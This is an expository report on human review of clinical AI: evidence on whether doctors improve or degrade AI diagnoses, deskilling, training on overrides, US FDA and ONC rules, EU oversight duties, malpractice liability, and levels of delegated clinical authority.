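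AI's lead over doctors was smaller still in a study of real emergency cases by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, described in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026). According to epocrates, an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis for 67.1% of 76 patients at triage, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for doctors. AI was more accurate than doctors in both studies, but they used different models and scoring, so simulation cannot explain the whole difference between their results. The OpenAI model also worked only from text.

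Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with doctors working separately, so the results show its error rate (17% and 20%) but not how well doctors would check it. A 17% error rate leaves many mistakes to correct, but generalists who solve only 36% of the hard cases would probably correct an even smaller share of MAI-DxO's mistakes, because those are likely to be in the hardest cases. If they corrected 20% of the mistakes, their review would reduce errors overall only if they changed fewer than about 4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, but it will also compare the AI with doctors' independent assessments, so it will not measure how well doctors check the AI either.

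### Is it harmful to review a stronger system?

Wachter expects doctors working with AI to provide the best care, and care by AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues disagree in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026). They argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, doctors who try to correct it will probably make the results worse. Two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

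Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises their main evidence, an analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. Combining people and AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. This is what the formula predicts if reviewers cannot tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The article also cites research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts. Automation bias lowers *c* and algorithm aversion raises *w*, and the same doctor can be prone to both.

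The evidence from medicine that having doctors check AI advice has no benefit is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. A review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone, and Everett's results suggest the same.

A study of lung cancer treatment plans gives some support to the claim of harm. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 doctors in China write 2,250 treatment plans. They scored each plan from 0 to 100 by how fully it met requirements that specialists had set for the case. Doctors scored 53.4 without help, 61.1 with a reference tool and 66.3 with an AI system that drew on the same knowledge base. The AI's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of doctors who had its help. But the score rewards completeness, so a doctor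 who deliberately left out an option would lose points even if omitting it was right for the patient. Several of the researchers work for the system's developer.

In all of these studies, the doctors and the AI worked from the same written or simulated cases. In a clinic, the doctor may know things that the record lacks, such as that the patient has stopped taking a drug or looks much sicker than his test results suggest. If so, she could correct mistakes that no one could find from the record alone, and *c* would be higher than these experiments imply.

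Doctors' extra knowledge of their patients is the best argument for having them check AI advice, but it does not guarantee good review. The health workers in Kano had examined their patients and were still barely more likely to follow helpful advice than unhelpful advice. A doctor can also give the AI the fact it is missing and ask it to reconsider, so her knowledge is as much a reason to have her supply information as to let her overrule the answer. However, some of what she knows, such as how ill someone looks, is hard to put into words.

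Hospitals also need to know that the AI is consistently better with their own patients. Epic's first sepsis model was much less accurate at Michigan than the company had reported, and a hospital that trusted the company's figures could have given up review too early. Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says that better scores on diagnosis or testing do not necessarily mean better care, and he wants comparisons that measure what happens to patients. His objection applies equally to studies that seem to favour review.

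In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many patients probably agree with him, but their preference is not evidence that a doctor's review would make the AI more accurate.

Reviewing only some of the AI's answers may be better than reviewing all or none. Gitau recommends that a model decline to answer when its confidence is low and refer the case to an expert. Suppose an AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases and flags 100 cases as uncertain, including 12 of its mistakes. A doctor who reviews the flagged cases, correcting half of the mistakes and wrongly changing 3% of the right answers, would fix six mistakes and add about three, reducing the total from 20 to about 17. Reviewing all 1,000 cases would raise the total to about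 39. Selective review works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and Gitau notes that medical imaging models are often overconfident.

### Loss of skill

Doctors can correct an AI only if they keep the skill to do so. The best-known evidence that they may lose it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the video. In a 2025 paper, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced such a tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

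The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully without them. But critics objected that the workload had also changed. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the period before and 1,382 in the period after, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may find fewer growths. Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill.

The detection rate with AI is also hard to interpret. At 25.3%, it was lower than the rate the doctors had achieved on their own before they had the tool. Their skill may have declined, with the AI making up only part of the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer growths to find, in which case the tool did not cause the lower rate. A before-and-after study cannot distinguish between these explanations. A decline in spotting growths on a video would also not necessarily mean a decline in diagnostic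 reasoning.

Later work has extended the argument to other specialties. Gitau warns that pathologists who leave routine bone marrow samples to AI will see fewer normal and abnormal cells, and may gradually lose the ability to notice its mistakes. The inference is reasonable, but he does not test it.

Even a moderate loss of skill could make a doctor's review almost useless. If her *c* fell from 50% to 30%, her final error rate with an AI that is wrong 10% of the time would rise from 7.7% to 9.7%. Emanuel and colleagues treat loss of skill as another reason to expect AI alone to overtake doctors with AI. But it also makes relying on AI riskier, because doctors would be less able to work without the software when it fails, as the VA's health record often did.

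### Overrides as training data

A developer could use doctors' overrides to improve the AI. LLM developers already train models on people's choices between two answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Learning from Disagreement*, by Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the company Altitude (2026), proposes doing the same with clinicians' choices. When a clinician rejects a recommendation and does something else, the record shows which of two treatments an expert preferred, and often how the patient later fared.

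However, an override may have little to do with whether the advice was right. Singh and colleagues distinguish five causes:

| Cause of the override | Example | What the developer should change |
|---|---|---|
| A fact missing from the record | The patient has stopped taking a drug | The information the AI receives |
| Clinical disagreement | The patient's potassium is too high for the drug | The AI's estimate of which treatment is better |
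| Lack of time or staff | The clinician plans to discuss the drug next week | Nothing |
| A local rule | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The AI's information about the clinic |
| Lack of skill or confidence | The clinician has never started a patient on this drug | The support the clinician receives |

Suppose the AI recommends an effective heart failure drug to 50 primary care clinicians, and 35 of them refer the patient to a cardiologist because they have never prescribed it. A model that treated every override as disagreement would stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this "suppression bias". Payment can have a similar effect, because a referral may earn the clinic money.

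A clinician's acceptance of advice can also be misleading. Singh and colleagues describe an inexperienced clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them. Her acceptances look like expert approval, so a model trained on them would learn to repeat its own mistakes.

The review formula suggests that overrides become less reliable as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the doctor who corrects half of its mistakes and replaces 3% of its right answers with wrong ones overrides it 77 times in 1,000 cases, and 27 of those overrides (35%) are wrong. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, she overrides it about 39 times, and 29 of those overrides (75%) are wrong. Training the AI on all of these overrides could make it worse.

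Singh and colleagues propose giving more weight to the choices of clinicians who are skilled in the relevant area:

probability of preferring the clinician's option = σ(β × (value of the clinician's option − value of the AI's recommendation))

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and β rises with the clinician's skill. If the clinician's option is better by one unit, a skilled clinician with a β of 3 would prefer it 95% of the time, while an unskilled one with a β of 0.5 would prefer it only 62% of the time. The model therefore learns more from the skilled clinician's choice.

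Developers cannot observe skill directly, and clinicians do not label their overrides as sound judgement, habit or lack of confidence. Singh and colleagues plan to infer these from patterns of overrides and patients' outcomes, but have not yet reported whether their predictions hold. Outcomes are a useful but imperfect measure of skill, because clinicians may override the AI more often for sicker patients, who do worse whatever the treatment. Agreement with the AI would be an even poorer measure, because a doctor who often corrected its mistakes would appear unskilled and the model would learn to give her judgement less weight.

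## Who is legally responsible for checking clinical AI

Doctors often miss an AI system's mistakes and sometimes overrule its right answers, but US law still relies on them to check it. Federal rules exempt some software from regulation because a clinician can review its advice, and if bad advice harms a patient, courts will probably hold the clinician responsible.

### The exemption in the Cures Act

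In US law, software that a company sells for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA can demand evidence about it before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of that category. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions that exempt software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
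2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition concerns what the software makes possible and how its maker intends people to use it. The maker does not have to show that clinicians review the advice, although the FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests. A tool could therefore qualify even if most doctors accepted its advice without reviewing it.

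To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended patients, the information the software uses, and how they built and tested it. The software should also point out missing or unexpected facts in the patient's record. This information could be very useful to doctors, but they may not have time to read it.

### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA's previous guidance, from September 2022, was stricter. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software had to offer more than one recommendation. Risk scores were also a problem. The National Law Review reports that the FDA was still defending positions like these in January 2025, when it rejected a petition against the guidance.

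A year later, the FDA relaxed some of its guidance. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the new guidance as a way to promote innovation in AI, although the text mentions AI techniques only once.

Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changed. Cooley describes it as a significant departure, under which software that gives a single recommendation can now be exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argues that the FDA reads the statute as before and has only chosen not to enforce it in some cases. The guidance supports Covington's reading. Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third condition, but the FDA does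 not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency could end that leniency without a change in the law.

Covington also points out that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate. That is often the judgement the doctor is supposed to check.

The FDA also moved its objection to urgent uses from the third condition to the fourth. It now reasons that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and that automation bias increases under time pressure.

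### A drug alert, a sepsis score and a language model

The table shows how the FDA treats five kinds of software, assuming that each meets the conditions not mentioned.

| Software | Treatment under the 2026 guidance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction or allergy alert | Exempt | Matches the patient's drugs to accepted sources |
| Score for future heart and circulation problems | Device, but FDA does not enforce the rules | Gives a single output, with no urgency |
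| The same score for the next 24 hours | Regulated device | Urgent |
| Sepsis alarm | Regulated device | Gives a specific diagnosis and is urgent |
| Ranked depression treatments, without the full studies behind the ranking | Regulated device | Clinician cannot review the basis |

Drug alerts fit the exemption easily, because a doctor can look up the two named drugs in a reference. In practice, doctors dismiss most of these alerts in seconds, but ignoring an alert doesn't introduce a new error. The fourth condition protects patients much less when the software proposes the treatment.

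The Epic Sepsis Model closely resembles the FDA's example of a regulated alarm, yet hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Angus, Khera and colleagues write in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (2025) that AI tools inside the EHR became widely available partly because some were outside the FDA's oversight. The 2026 guidance is also non-binding, so listing sepsis alarms as devices does not by itself require anyone to submit one for review.

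None of the FDA's examples is about LLMs. The nearest is software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results for a clinician to review. If a US clinic used a tool like Penda's AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes, the tool would probably meet the first two conditions because it reads ordinary medical information. It would meet the third because it advises a clinician. The fourth would be harder to meet, because the FDA wants clinicians to be able to judge whether the data used to develop a tool represent their own patients, and a developer can describe the enormous body of text used to train an LLM only in general terms. The reasons an LLM gives for its advice may also differ from what produced the advice.

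The depression example suggests a partial solution. An LLM that linked each recommendation to the relevant passage of a guideline would have a stronger case for exemption than one that only gave a plausible explanation. But the FDA accepts that one product can contain both regulated and exempt functions, so the tool's routine advice could be exempt while its red alerts about possible emergencies, which would closely resemble sepsis alarms, might not be.

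### The disclosure rule and its repeal

From January 2025, a separate federal rule required vendors of certified EHR software to make 31 facts about each predictive tool available to users, including hospitals. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them: who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, the data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the vendor would monitor it. The rule also required vendors to manage the tools' risks.

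ONC's HTI-1 rule covered software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, recommendation or similar output, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI* concludes that the rule would probably also cover large language models if an EHR vendor supplied them to support decisions. The rule might therefore not cover a tool from an outside company, even if doctors used it for the same purpose.

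On October 26, 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalized a rule that repeals these duties from December 28. It had proposed the repeal in December 2025. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that ONC scaled back its overall deregulation plan. But *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes a complete removal of the disclosure and risk-management requirements for predictive tools.

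ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety fell under the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. It expects the whole rule, which also drops many older requirements, to save $1.55 billion. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, welcomed several of the changes.

A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some argued that the disclosures were mainly for the hospital staff who choose software and monitor its safety. That seems right, because a doctor on a night shift was unlikely to study how Epic's first model dated the onset of sepsis, but a hospital analyst who did so might have noticed that the date depended on doctors' own orders. ONC's argument that the FDA will handle safety is also weak for tools that the FDA exempts or chooses not to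 regulate.

The disclosures had limits because vendors supplied the facts themselves. Epic would presumably have disclosed its own accuracy figures, which were much better than Michigan's. A hospital would still have had to test the model locally, but it could have compared its results with Epic's figures.

Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals now write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and ask for them again whenever a vendor updates a model. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and may also lack analysts to test the tool.

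### The oversight duty in Europe

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including many AI medical devices, to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The Act does not exempt a system just because a clinician can review its advice. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

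Under the law as passed in 2024, these duties were due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing a delay to August 2028.

A duty to oversee AI does not make the oversight effective. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. For example, a doctor may be free to reject any AI draft but have only a few seconds to read each one.

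Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In radiology, a radiologist might correct errors in an AI report on one patient, a system designer might watch for a decline in accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer might order retraining. The radiologist cannot do all three jobs. If a model's accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, she sees one extra mistake in every 20 reports on average, which she could easily put down to chance.

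### Following or rejecting AI advice

Malpractice law usually compares a doctor's care with that of a competent colleague, whether or not the doctor used AI. If a doctor follows an AI system's recommendation to give an unusually high dose and it injures the patient, the patient's lawyer can argue that the doctor departed from normal care. If the doctor gives the normal dose instead and the patient does badly, the doctor has a strong defence, even if the AI's recommendation was right.

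The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that liability law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm their existing plans. Doctors would then lose the benefit of its advice in the cases where it would add to what they know. This incentive could change if using AI became normal practice, because a doctor who rejected its advice might then be departing from normal care.

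Jurors' attitudes may already be moving in that direction. In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia and colleagues described malpractice cases to about 2,000 US adults. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not similarly improve participants' judgements of doctors.

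In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI. US adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing a brain bleed. About 73% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if the AI had found the bleed, compared with 56% if he had not used AI and 50% if the AI had missed the bleed too. A similar story about a missed cancer gave similar results. The exact percentages mean little because the participants decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case.

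These results give radiologists a legal reason to agree whenever AI flags something. Radiologists who do so might miss fewer bleeds, but they would also send more healthy patients for further tests. The law could therefore unintentionally increase automation bias.

In the brain bleed case, the effect was smaller when Bernstein's team told participants that half of the AI's positive findings were false. Only about 49% then blamed the radiologist who had disagreed with it. A doctor might therefore defend herself better if her hospital had measured how often the tool's alarms were false. The repeal of the federal disclosure rule may make such evidence harder to obtain.

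### Is it fair to sue the reviewer?

Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law specialist, has asked whether it is fair to make doctors check AI that they have learned to trust. In her example, the AI is right 20 times in a row and then makes a mistake, and the patient sues the doctor. Wachter recounts their discussion in Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026).

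Twenty correct answers in a row are weak evidence that a system is safe. An AI that is wrong 5% of the time has a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A doctor could therefore easily come to trust such a system from her own experience. She needs the hospital or the vendor to tell her the error rate across thousands of cases.

There is still a good case for holding doctors responsible. The doctor can examine the patient, ask another question and refuse the software's advice, which the developer cannot do from a distance. If nobody could blame her for approving a dangerous order, she would have less reason to read it. And an injured patient can claim against someone who is insured, instead of having to prove a defect in software that even its developers may not fully understand.

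This argument is strongest for mistakes that a careful doctor would notice, such as a drug to which the patient is plainly allergic. It is much weaker when noticing the mistake would take ten minutes and the hospital has allowed one, because greater legal pressure doesn't give the doctor more time. It would then be fairer to hold the hospital liable for allowing too little time and the vendor liable for defects in its product. But the vendor may have used its contract to pass its liability costs to the hospital, as EHR vendors did with "hold harmless" clauses. Hospitals buying AI can refuse such clauses, or at least insist that vendors pay for faults that no reasonable user could have found.

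Utah may move some responsibility to companies by law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state's AI office published on November 24 for the 2027 session. A company whose AI provides care would be accountable as a provider, and the draft would give no protection from malpractice claims. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and lists five things that do not count. Courts could use a definition like this to judge whether a doctor's signature reflected meaningful review, though the office describes the wording as "not set in stone".

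### Monitoring after launch

Checks on individual patients rarely show whether a model is getting worse, so someone has to track its results over time. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued guidance that recommends ongoing quality monitoring, local checks for risk and bias, staff training and confidential reporting of AI safety problems. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital does not lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

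Angus and colleagues write that most standards for responsible AI focus on safety, such as detecting invented content, or on whether an institution followed the right process. They seldom address whether patients do better. A hospital could meet these standards with a tool like Yale's kidney alert, which worked as designed but did not improve outcomes.

Clinicians also seem to have little formal part in monitoring. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil does not name the review, and his claim that oversight ends when software goes live is too strong, because a paper about building a model may not describe what the hospital did later. In the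 2024 national survey, nearly half of the hospitals with predictive models did test and monitor most of them. Both findings could be true, since those hospitals may have left the work to data analysts.

A hospital that keeps records of its reviews could learn how often reviewers overrule its AI, as a Medicare programme shows. The programme, WISeR, uses AI in six states to help decide whether Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinical review, according to records that Nonalgorithmic describes. Reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the AI's refusals. They may not have been right every time, but they reversed enough refusals to justify an investigation. The vendors also earn part of their pay from savings on refused treatments, which gives them a reason to refuse too often.

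Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals record which alerts their clinicians override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. The review times would be particularly useful because they could reveal a problem before any patient had been harmed. If doctors approved 500-word drafts in five seconds each, the hospital would know that the doctors were not reading them.

### Five levels of delegated authority

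The Cures Act exemption assumes that software advises a clinician, who then acts. Newer systems can also prepare orders, write to patients and carry out a series of steps. In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework for such systems, arguing that they should have to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce 2026, *AMA*).

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of authority. The table illustrates them with the blood thinner heparin.

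| Level | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Provide information | Show the latest clotting test |
| A1: advisory decision support | Recommend an action | Suggest a lower dose |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action for a clinician to authorise | Fill in an order for the lower dose, ready to sign |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Act within limits, without approval for each case | Lower the dose within a range the hospital has set |
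| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt to changes | Choose the tests and doses throughout treatment |

The level applies to a particular task in a particular workflow, not to a product. The same system could advise on heparin (A1) and renew a routine prescription without a doctor's approval (A3). The hospital would record what the system may do and under what conditions, along with the evidence that this is safe. If those conditions no longer held, the hospital would reduce or suspend the system's authority.

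Utah's draft classifies systems in a similar way. Its "assistive" systems take no clinical action without a provider's decision, so they belong at A2 or below. Its "directive" systems follow an approved written protocol and act before a provider reviews the case, so they correspond roughly to A3.

The boundary between A2 and A3 will probably be the hardest to maintain. Liu and Liu require the clinician's approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. A doctor who signs 40 prepared orders without reading them gives explicit but uninformed approval. The software is then effectively acting at A3 without the limits and safety evidence that A3 requires. A hospital could detect this by timing approvals or by occasionally inserting a harmless test error to see whether anyone stops it.

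Liu and Liu do not claim that their scheme shows any system to be reliable, and they accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks. They call for independent tests of whether different people would assign a system to the same level and how much work the scheme would create. Both matter because a vendor would have good reason to describe its product as A2 and leave the checking and the blame with the doctor.
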